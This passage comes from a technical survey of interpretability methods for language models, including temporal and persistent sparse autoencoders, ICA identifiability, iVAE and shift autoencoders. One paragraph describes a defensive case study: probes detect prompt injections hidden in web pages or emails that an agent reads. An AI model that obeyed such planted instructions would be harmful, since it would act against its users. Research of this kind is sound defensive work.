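They then probed the components on MMLU, a set of exam questions, for the subject of a question, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. T-SAEs did clearly better than both baselines at identifying the subject and the question, with little or no loss on part of speech. The table shows how changes to the method affected accuracy on Pythia with five components.

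| Change to the T-SAE | Subject | Which question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random recent token instead of the previous one | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Make half of the components high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Penalise change between tokens, without comparing texts | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

The contrastive loss rewards components that tell texts apart, which is close to training them to identify the question. In the first row, enforcing consistency over longer distances made it much easier to tell which question a token came from, but slightly harder to tell its subject. Greater persistence can therefore add information about a particular text without adding any about its topic.

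T-SAE's high-level components were also better for steering. Across 30 concepts, they better balanced producing the concept with keeping the text coherent, as graded by a Llama model. Steering strongly with ordinary components often made the model repeat a word. This difference makes sense because steering usually adds a direction at every token, which is closer to how a persistent component normally behaves.

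### A separate timescale for each component

Choosing in advance that 20% of components should be slow is somewhat arbitrary. A Persistent SAE instead learns a persistence λⱼ, between 0 and 0.999, for each component. Its encoder computes sparse values aⱼ(t) from the current activation and uses them to update a running state:

hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t)

The decoder reconstructs the activation from the states. A component with λ = 0 works as in an ordinary SAE. At λ = 0.9 a state loses half its value in about 7 tokens, and at λ = 0.99 in about 69. Training increases λⱼ only when the old state helps reconstruct later activations. Training sequences were 256 tokens long, so they contain little information about much longer timescales.

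*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* compares the method with three other designs, all with 16,384 components and a sparsity target of 20.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | T-SAE | Persistent SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, Pythia-160M | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Variance explained, Gemma 2 2B | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Labeling score, Pythia-160M | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Labeling score, Gemma 2 2B | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

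States stay nonzero after the encoder's values return to zero, so the decoder receives more than 20 nonzero entries. When the researchers kept only 20, the reconstruction was still within the range of the ordinary SAEs.

The retrained T-SAE partly contradicts the original results. On Pythia, its high-level components changed more from token to token than its low-level ones (0.18 versus 0.11, where lower is smoother), whereas Bhalla and colleagues had reported the opposite (0.09 versus 0.17). On Gemma, both papers found that the high-level components were smoother (0.10 versus 0.15). The T-SAE's division into slow and fast components may therefore depend on training details.

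Most components of the Persistent SAE were fast. The slowest 1% had lower labeling scores than the fastest half (0.84 vs. 0.93 on Pythia and 0.79 vs. 0.89 on Gemma), but their states tracked a text's subject well. The researchers joined MMLU passages on different subjects and trained a linear probe to predict the current subject. The probe worked nearly as well with the slowest components as with components chosen using subject labels.

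Slow states have an advantage on this task because they combine evidence from many tokens. The paper reports that adding running averages to an already trained SAE does not reproduce the Persistent SAE's overall advantage, which suggests that learning the directions and timescales together helps.

The same issue affects a case study on prompt injection, in which someone hides a malicious instruction in a web page or email that an AI agent reads. The researchers passed records of agents' work through Gemma 2 2B, trained a probe at the end of the untrusted passage to detect an injection, and tested it up to 350 tokens later. Fast and ordinary components worked best at the start but fell towards chance at later tokens, while slow states kept more of the signal.

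Some of this memory comes from the SAE itself. At λ = 0.999, about 70% of a state remains after 350 tokens, even if the language model no longer represents the injection. This persistence is useful for monitoring but is weak evidence about the model's own factors. To test the model itself, a second experiment asked Gemma whether an injection had occurred and pushed its activation along directions built from the components. The slow components' directions changed its answer the most, so these directions do affect Gemma's later computation.

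### Averaging over a conversational turn

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) use a simpler method in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. They average the activations over each turn of a conversation and train an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on the averages.

If x = As on every token, the average activation is A times the average factor values, so averaging leaves the mixing matrix unchanged. Assistant turns in the held-out test set contain about 168 tokens on average. Averaging over that many tokens preserves all the variance of a factor that is constant within each turn, but only 1/168 of the variance of one that varies independently from token to token. The SAE's input therefore varies mainly with factors whose average level differs between turns.

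Der and colleagues tested the method on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with 32,768 components and 128 active on average. They also trained a nested SAE, in which half of the components reconstruct turn averages and all of them together reconstruct single tokens.

| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

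A turn-averaged SAE is useless for reconstructing single tokens because its error of 1 is the same as that of an all-zero reconstruction. The nested version reconstructs both single tokens and turn averages, with a small loss in accuracy.

One of the chosen examples is the false answer "The highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9 is 95". On this example, the turn-averaged SAE had active components for incorrect answers to number puzzles, while the per-token SAE's active components were only for digits and arithmetic.

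On 2,000 turns, a language model judged which of two lists of component labels better covered a structured summary of the turn. Turn-averaged components won 87.9% of their comparisons. But when the judge had to pick the right turn from ten candidates, it was 95.0% accurate with the strongest per-token components and 73.9% accurate with turn-averaged ones, because averaging keeps a turn's general character but loses the details that distinguish it from other turns.

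The coverage result is fragile. In a separate check of the judge, the win rate fell to chance when the researchers wrote the beginning of the judge's answer, although a second judge favoured turn averages with or without the prewritten opening. The turn-averaged SAE's labels were also based on whole turns, while the per-token SAE's were based on highlighted tokens. Labels based on whole turns are more likely to describe whole turns, even if the components are no better.

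### Whether slow factors are the meaningful ones

Bhalla and colleagues associate slow change with meaning and fast change with syntax. Der and colleagues object that conceptual components of per-token SAEs commonly activate at scattered positions, though they state this as an observation without giving a measurement.

A factor's values can change quickly from token to token while the rate at which it is active changes slowly. Suppose half of all turns are about medicine, and a factor is active on a random 5% of tokens in those turns and never elsewhere. Its lag-one autocorrelation is only 0.03, so a method that selects for smoothness would classify it as fast-changing, and it would barely improve the T-SAE's contrastive term. Yet in a medical turn of 100 tokens, the factor is active at least once 99.4% of the time, so its average over the turn identifies the topic almost perfectly.

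Turn averages measure this rate directly, and the states of a Persistent SAE measure it over recent tokens. Consistent with this, the Persistent SAE's slower components were active relatively often on punctuation and conjunctions, which are scattered through a text, while their states followed the text's topic.

Some of the scatter may come from the SAE itself, because a topic factor present on every token might exceed the SAE's threshold on only a few. The finding that activations stay aligned with a component's direction after the component stops being active supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, since related factors with similar directions could also keep the alignment high. ICA has no such threshold, and some ICA components for finance stayed active over several words even though ICA ignores token order.

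Slow factors can also have little to do with meaning. In conversations, TFA's predictable codes separated tokens by speaker and by position, which change slowly but don't indicate the topic. Quick changes can also matter to meaning, since a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Slowness seems to be a good way to find factors for subject and context, but a poor definition of what is semantic.

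### Helpful biases without a guarantee

The evidence that the temporal assumption helps is experimental for TFA, T-SAEs, Persistent SAEs and turn-averaged SAEs. Lubana and colleagues prove results about ordinary SAEs, but those results do not show that TFA recovers true factors.

In TFA, even the split between predictable and novel parts depends on training. Both parts can account for the same content in the activation, and in some runs the novel part suddenly came to account for most of the activation. This happened often on Llama with TopK, until the researchers switched to BatchTopK.

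The T-SAE's contrastive term depends only on cosine similarities, which do not change when the high-level codes are rotated. The term can therefore influence which subspace the high-level components describe, but the choice of axes within that subspace depends on sparsity and nonnegativity.

Persistent SAEs are closer to the classical theory. If the encoder's values were independent over time, each state would have a lag-one autocorrelation of λⱼ. AMUSE can identify uncorrelated factors when their autocorrelations differ, but only if there are no more factors than dimensions. These SAEs have 16,384 components for activations of 768 or 2,304 dimensions.

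### A causal model with an identifiability claim

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, do offer a proof. They keep x = As and add a linear model of how factors influence each other:

s(t) = B₁s(t − 1) + B₂s(t − 2) + … + Ms(t) + ε(t)

The matrices B₁, B₂ and so on contain delayed effects, such as one word making another likely later. M contains effects within a token and has no cycles. The noise ε(t) is independent across factors and tokens.

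Their main result covers delays of one token. It states that the factors are identifiable, up to order and scale, if:

- the factors have a smooth, strictly positive probability density
- past values change that density in enough different ways
- no current factor has a neighbour that is also linked to all of its other neighbours
- the learned model fits the data with as few links as possible

Identifying the causal links also requires that directly linked factors have different delayed causes. The first condition already excludes factors that are exactly zero on most tokens.

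The difficult part is separating M from the mixing matrix. Suppose a *month* factor depends only on its own past, and a *date* factor follows

date(t) = 0.4 date(t − 1) + 0.5 month(t) + ε(t)

Define a new factor, date′ = date − 0.5 month. Then

date′(t) = 0.4 date′(t − 1) + 0.2 month(t − 1) + ε(t)

With a suitable change to *month*'s direction in A, this model produces exactly the same activations. The effect within a token is now a delayed effect, and *date* is now a mixture. Counting causal links does not distinguish the two versions, because both have one link from *month* to *date*. If *date* also influenced many other factors on the next token, the second version would need an extra link for each, and a preference for fewer links could favour the original.

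The second condition has to exclude examples like this one, but as printed it seems to exclude every model with one-token delays. It requires many linearly independent vectors, built from derivatives that measure how factor values two tokens back affect the density of later values. With one-token delays, those earlier values affect the current token only through the token in between, so many of the derivatives are always zero and too few of the vectors can be independent. Revising the condition might repair the result.

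To fit the model, Song and colleagues train a linear encoder and decoder and estimate the noise as

ε̂(t) = ŝ(t) − Mŝ(t) − B₁ŝ(t − 1) − B₂ŝ(t − 2) − …

where ŝ contains the estimated factors. The loss adds an ℓ1 penalty on ε̂ and another on the entries of M and the B matrices to the reconstruction error. The first penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior, which they chose because Gaussian noise would leave a rotation undetermined, as in ICA. Sparsity therefore applies to what the past and the other factors do not explain, much as in TFA. In the *month* and *date* example, the second penalty favours the wrong version, because its coefficient is 0.2 instead of 0.5.

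On synthetic data with 128 to 1,024 factors, the method reached an MCC of about 0.9, while an earlier causal method ran out of memory above 200 factors. This is an advance in scale, but the synthetic data followed the linear model exactly.

Song and colleagues then trained the method on Pythia-160M activations from 50 million tokens, allowing delays of up to 20 tokens. On SAEBench, it scored close to ordinary SAEs. Its sparse probing score was 0.674, compared with 0.656 for a ReLU SAE and 0.714 for a TopK SAE. Its labeling score was 0.688, compared with 0.679 for ReLU and 0.682 for TopK.

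One test of whether the method finds known relations used legal, XML and email texts with recurring patterns. The score was the coefficient of the top pair of components divided by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. For legal text it was 19.95, compared with 0.54 for a regression fitted to ordinary SAE components. The gaps were smaller for XML (8.63 and 0.94) and email (2.66 and 0.74). The score favours the method because the ℓ1 penalty pushes most coefficients towards zero, which reduces the standard deviation.

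The case studies use 3,072 components, four times as many as Pythia-160M has dimensions, so the identifiability result would not cover them even if its condition were repaired. In a legal text, a component for "appeals" had a delayed effect on one for "affirmed", the word a higher court uses when it upholds a decision. Nationality adjectives had a delayed effect of 0.81 on the nouns that follow them. Within a token, a component for months had an effect of only 0.02 on one for full dates. These relations are easy to understand, but word counts from the same texts would probably reveal most of them. Showing that Pythia itself uses these links would require changing the first component in each pair and checking whether the second changes too.

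## Dependent factors and nonlinear mixing

Comon's theorem assumes that factors are independent and mix linearly. Factors in language are often dependent because topic and style are related. Legal text is usually formal, for example, and recipes contain many commands. The mixing may also be nonlinear, since a network's layers are nonlinear. Some methods can handle one or both problems, but they need extra information, such as pairs of related texts or a division of the data into groups.

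### How correlation limits whitened components

Suppose two factors have variance 1 and correlation ρ. Whitening forces the components to be uncorrelated, so they cannot both equal the factors. To find the best compromise, let C be the factors' covariance matrix, with ones on the diagonal and ρ off it. Every set of whitened components has the form u = QC^(−1/2)s, where Q is a rotation or reflection, and the correlations between components and factors are the entries of QC^(1/2). The matched pairs are on the diagonal, whose sum is largest when Q is the identity. Since C has eigenvalues 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ, the highest possible average correlation is

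(√(1 + ρ) + √(1 − ρ))/2

| Correlation between factors | Best average correlation with the truth | Change in the other factor, per unit change in the intended one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

A high MCC can mislead someone who wants to edit the network, as the last column shows. At ρ = 0.8 the MCC is 0.89, but because the activation is x = AC^(1/2)u, raising the first component by 1 raises its own factor by 0.89 and the other factor by 0.45. An analyst could instead recover one factor exactly, but the other component's correlation with its factor would then be at most √(1 − ρ²), or 0.6.

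The limit matters most for broad factors that overlap heavily. If 20% of tokens are in legal text, 30% are in formal text and all the legal text is formal, the correlation is 0.76 and the limit is 0.91. But if "Paris" is active on 0.1% of tokens and "city" on 1%, including all the Paris tokens, the correlation is 0.31 and the limit is 0.99. The limit is lower for large groups of related factors than for pairs. If ten factors all have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the limit is 0.87, and for a hundred it is 0.77.

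This limit follows from whitening alone, so no choice of contrast function can avoid it. It applies to PCA, FastICA, AMUSE and SOBI, and the rotation any of these methods finds may be worse than the best compromise. The limit does not apply to SAEs, because they do not require uncorrelated components.

### Independence or sparsity in brain imaging

ICA sometimes separates dependent factors fairly well, and brain imaging researchers have argued about why. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity at many small locations in the brain, and ICA is used to split the recordings into overlapping patterns. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues argued that two ICA algorithms, infomax and FastICA, succeed on these recordings because the patterns are sparse (*Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, 2009).

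One experiment used two artificial images, each with an active box on a background. Values averaged 2 inside the box and −1 outside it. Moving the boxes changed how much they overlapped, and therefore how dependent the images were. Infomax and FastICA separated mixtures of images with small boxes even when the images were somewhat dependent. Both algorithms failed with medium and large boxes, and for infomax the position of the boxes made little difference. Sparsity, meaning a mostly empty image, therefore seemed to matter more than independence.

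Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* that changing the size of a box also changes the distribution of the image's values. The source in ICA is the whole image, including the background. With medium and large boxes, its values form two clusters and have an excess kurtosis near zero, much like an on/off factor that is active about 21% of the time. The standard versions of infomax and FastICA suit sources with a single peak and heavy tails, so one would expect them to fail here.

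To test this explanation, Calhoun and colleagues drew independent sources with the same distributions as the original images and added a very large box. They averaged the results over 100 sets of sources, each with a different random mixing matrix. They also tried infomax with a sub-Gaussian density and ICA-EBM, an algorithm that adapts to many kinds of distribution. The table gives the separation error, which is 0 for perfect separation. They consider an error below 0.1 good.

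| Box | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | Infomax, super-Gaussian | Infomax, sub-Gaussian | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Calhoun and colleagues emphasise the last row, where the standard algorithms do best on the least sparse images. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because ICA first subtracts the mean. In an image that is almost entirely active, this leaves most values near zero and a few far below it, which makes the image sparse. Calhoun and colleagues also note that sparsity depends on the choice of zero point. The medium and large boxes are better evidence, because ICA-EBM separated them well even though their values form two clusters and so are not sparse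 around any zero point.

Daubechies and colleagues also discussed two signals that ICA had separated successfully. They described the signals as Gaussian, which would mean that something other than non-Gaussianity had made the separation possible. But according to Calhoun and colleagues, each signal switches at random between a wide and a narrow Gaussian. The resulting distributions have heavy tails, with excess kurtosis of 3.1 and 3.5, so standard ICA should work. This answers the claim that the signals were Gaussian, but it does not establish that they were independent.

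The reply is convincing about ICA in general, because algorithms with a suitable contrast function separated independent sources that were not sparse. The criticism by Daubechies and colleagues still has some merit for the two algorithms most people were using, because those work best on heavy-tailed sources.

### Why independence cannot undo a nonlinear mixture

If the mixing is nonlinear, independence no longer identifies the factors. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved this in 1999 by constructing independent components that are still mixtures of the true factors.

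Suppose two independent factors are uniform between 0 and 1, and a researcher observes x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁. The construction has two steps:

1. Let y₁ be the rank of x₁, meaning the fraction of the data with a smaller x₁.
2. Let y₂ be the rank of x₂ among only those data points that have the same x₁.

Whatever x₁ is, y₂ is uniform between 0 and 1, so y₁ and y₂ are exactly independent. But neither component corresponds to a single factor. The first, y₁, depends only on the sum of the factors, and whenever that sum is at most 1, y₂ = s₁/(s₁ + s₂), the first factor's share of the sum. For example, if s₁ = 0.1 and s₂ = 0.4, then y₁ = 0.125 and y₂ = 0.2.

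The same steps work for any number of continuous variables, if each one is ranked among data points with the same values for all the earlier ones. Taking the variables in a different order usually gives different components that are just as independent. In this example the true mixing was linear, so Comon's theorem would have guaranteed that the factors could be identified if the researcher had considered only linear unmixing, but that guarantee does not hold when nonlinear functions are allowed.

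Ordinary variational autoencoders (VAEs) have the same problem. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) shows that replacing the Gaussian prior with another fixed prior does not help. With any continuous prior, one can convert each factor to a Gaussian, rotate the result and convert it back. This leaves the prior unchanged, and the decoder can compensate for the change in the factors. To guarantee recovery of the factors, a researcher must restrict the mixing function or know more about the factors.

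### Time-contrastive learning

Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced time-contrastive learning (TCL) in 2016. It divides a recording into segments and trains a neural network to predict which segment each observation came from. The segment numbers require no manual labeling, since they only indicate when an observation occurred, but they can be enough to undo a nonlinear mixture.

Suppose the mixing function is invertible and the same in every segment, while the factors are independent Gaussians whose variances change between segments. An ideal classifier has to learn the log-ratio of the data's density in segment t to its density in segment 1. The mixing function stretches space equally in both segments, so its effect cancels, which leaves

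log pₜ(x) − log p₁(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(t) sᵢ² + constant

where wᵢ(t) is half the difference between the inverse variances of factor i in segments 1 and t. If the classifier's final layer is linear and its last hidden layer has one unit per factor, that hidden layer must contain the squares of the factors, up to an invertible linear transformation. This requires enough segments, with variances that change in sufficiently different ways. If the factors' variances also change independently of each other, linear ICA can then separate the squares. The signs of the factors remain unknown, because s and −s have the same square.

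Time-contrastive learning extends the older method of separating sources by their changing variance to nonlinear mixing. In practice, however, its classifier can identify segments accurately without separating the factors. This happened on data that Khemakhem and colleagues created, in which one variable's average changed so much between segments that it was enough to identify them.

### Identifiable variational autoencoders

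Khemakhem and colleagues generalised the idea in the identifiable VAE, or iVAE. Each observation comes with a second observed variable u, such as a segment number, a class label or an earlier observation. The prior for the factors depends on u, and the VAE learns this dependence along with the encoder and decoder. For n factors, the main conditions are:

- the activation is x = f(s) plus independent noise, where f is one-to-one but can otherwise be any function
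- given u, the factors are independent
- given u, the log-density of each factor is a weighted sum of k fixed functions of the factor, plus terms that do not depend on both the factor and u, where u sets the weights
- there are nk + 1 values of u for which these weights differ in linearly independent ways

For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both change, the k = 2 functions are s and s². With 768 factors, the last condition would require at least 1,537 groups. A large text collection has far more documents than that, but a short document provides little data about its own distribution.

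These conditions identify the fixed functions of the factors up to an invertible linear transformation. Mild smoothness conditions remove this linear mixing if k is at least 2. If k = 1, the function must also be non-monotonic, such as s². The order of the factors and a separate transformation of each one remain undetermined, so a component might be the cube of a factor.

Gaussian factors whose means change while their variances stay fixed are an important exception. Rotating the factors together with their means gives another model that fits equally well. If genre only shifted the means of such factors, knowing the genre of each text would not determine which rotation is correct.

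The second condition is weaker than ordinary independence, so iVAE can also help with correlated factors. *Legal* and *formal* may be correlated across a whole collection because contracts score high on both and chat messages score low on both. The condition requires only that the two be independent within contracts and within chat messages. The fourth condition must also hold, and it fails if u always changes the two factors' weights in the same proportion.

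In a simulation with five factors and 40 segments of 1,000 observations each, iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95, while three kinds of VAE without the extra variable failed to recover the factors. When the number of segments varied from 10 to 50, iVAE did slightly better than TCL. It also worked on data where the TCL classifier had failed. Khemakhem and colleagues claimed that their theorem covered discrete observations, but later withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. The theorem assumes that every factor has a probability density, which excludes factors that are exactly zero on most tokens. It also requires at least as many dimensions as factors, so it does not cover superposition.

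Class labels can replace time segments and allow weaker assumptions about the distributions. In an example from *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025), sharks have the concepts *predator*, *sleek body* and *ocean*, while turtles have *ocean* and *shell*. The concepts must be independent given the class, and the method must favour models in which each class affects few concepts. Under some further conditions, comparing the two classes guarantees that the components for *predator* and *sleek body* do not depend on *ocean* or *shell*. Those two components may still be mixed with each other, and separating them would require a class that has only one of the two concepts. Such partial guarantees are useful when only some factors are identifiable. The method is only partly unsupervised, because someone has to supply the classes.

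These results have a common basis in how the factors' log-density changes from one observed condition to another, which Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) study in *Concept Modulation Models*. This change is the same log-ratio that a TCL classifier learns. The paper extends Squires and Ravikumar's framework to data with an extra observed variable. In this setting, the assumptions about the factors permit only transformations that preserve all these changes.

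### Learning from differences between texts

Sparse Shift Autoencoders (SSAEs) use pairs of texts as the extra information. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". The shape and the object stay the same, while the other three concepts change. If x = As for both texts, the difference in their activations is A times the difference in their factor values, so the unchanged concepts cancel.

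An SSAE encodes this difference with a linear map, plus an offset, and rebuilds it with another. Training limits the average size of the code, so that the SSAE explains each difference with as few changes as possible. The method does not need to know which concepts changed. It identifies the changing concepts, up to order and scale, under these conditions:

- the mixing is linear, and the directions of all concepts that ever change within a pair are linearly independent
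- for each concept, the pairs in which it stays the same include changes to every other concept
- the sizes of the changes vary continuously and cover all directions
- the SSAE has the correct number of components and the correct limit on the average number of changes

The first condition allows a layer to have more factors than dimensions, provided that few enough of them change within pairs. The second allows correlated concepts, so *legal* and *formal* can change together in most pairs as long as each sometimes changes without the other. The last condition is difficult to meet in practice, so Joshi and colleagues used as many components as the activation has dimensions. They also replaced the theorem's count of changes with an ℓ1 constraint, which is easier to train with.

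They tested SSAEs on the last token's activation at the final layer of Gemma 2 2B. The table compares MCCs measured against concept labels, which only the linear probe used in training. GemmaScope is a public collection of SAEs.

| Data | SSAE | GemmaScope | TopK SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words, language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Single words, up to two concepts change | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
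| Single words, one of two correlated concepts changes | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Biographies, gender and profession | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

The SSAE's largest advantage over the SAEs is in the third row, but that test is easier than it sounds because at most one concept changes in each pair. Under the linear model, every difference therefore already points along a single factor's direction, and the method only has to tell two directions apart. The advantage is smaller on the four real-world datasets. For refusal it is well within the variation between runs, and for the biographies the SSAE's score has a standard deviation of 0.21.

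Joshi and colleagues also tested steering. The SSAE's direction for changing English to French, learned from words for occupations, worked better on words for household objects than the directions from ordinary SAEs did. Steering was generally more accurate when the MCC was higher. But when they gave the SSAE more components than there were changing concepts, the MCC fell substantially while steering accuracy rose, so the MCC is an imperfect measure of how useful the learned directions are.

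SSAEs receive no concept labels during training, but the choice of pairs can provide much of the same information. The experiments used contrastive pairs, which people or language models construct so that chosen concepts differ. Joshi and colleagues say that one could instead pair prompts at random. That would remove the supervision, but it would also make the guarantee much less attractive, because every factor that varies anywhere in the collection would change in some pair, and the theorem would again require at least as many dimensions as varying factors. Random pairing would also make rare factors less sparse, since a factor active on 1% of texts differs in about 2% of random pairs.

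### Activations as log-probabilities of concepts

Concept Component Analysis (ConCA) keeps the linear mixture but changes what the factors are. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, treat a concept as a hidden variable with a few possible values, such as past or present tense. Concepts may depend on each other in any way. They argue that the vector a language model uses to predict the next token is approximately

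x ≈ A · (log-probabilities of every value of every concept, given the text) + b

If a text is in French with probability 0.99, the entry for French is log 0.99 ≈ −0.01. If the probability is 0.01, the entry is about −4.6. An active concept therefore has a value near zero, whereas in an SAE, an inactive concept has a value of zero.

The theorem has three main conditions. The model's output vectors for different tokens must span the whole space. The text so far must almost completely determine the concepts. And the probabilities of the concepts given only the next token must be nearly the same for every token.

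The third condition seems unrealistic for some concepts. For example, if the next token is "maison", the text is probably French, and if it is "house", the text is probably English. The theorem also describes what activations contain, and does not show that anyone can recover the individual log-probabilities. To recover them, Liu and colleagues rely on a sparsity prior and older theorems about sparse dictionaries, which have demanding conditions of their own.

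Liu and colleagues' network has a linear encoder followed by normalisation, and a linear decoder. Since inactive concepts have large negative values, the sparsity penalty applies to the exponentials of the components, which in theory are probabilities. In practice, they use smoother functions instead, which make training easier. The sparsity prior does not fit the theorem very well, because the probabilities of a concept's possible values add up to 1. A thousand yes/no concepts would give 2,000 entries, and about half of them would be close to 1 on every text.

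Liu and colleagues trained ConCA on 200 million tokens from the Pile, using three sizes of Pythia, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. The baselines were TopK, BatchTopK and p-annealing SAEs, the last of which gradually change their sparsity penalty during training. For each of 27 contrasts between texts that differ in one concept, they trained a linear classifier and measured how well its output correlated with the components. The best version of ConCA scored about 0.70–0.80, compared with 0.60–0.70 for the SAEs. The p-annealing SAE had a lower reconstruction error than ConCA.

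This comparison may favour ConCA because its components, like the classifier's output, have no threshold. If an SAE found exactly the classifier's direction and the values along it were Gaussian, setting the negative values to zero would alone reduce the correlation from 1 to 0.86. A gap of about 0.1 therefore does not necessarily mean that the SAE found worse directions. On 113 classification tasks with 4 to 128 training examples each, ConCA often scored higher than the SAEs, but the differences were not statistically significant. It did better on nearly all of eight further tests whose texts differed systematically from the training texts.

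ConCA trains on ordinary text, without labels or pairs, so it is less supervised than SSAEs. However, the labeled contrasts affected the choice of method. Liu and colleagues compared 21 configurations on Pythia-70M and selected three for the main experiments, partly by their correlation with the supervised classifiers. They then used the same measure to compare ConCA with SAEs, so ConCA's reported advantage may be somewhat overstated, especially on Pythia-70M.
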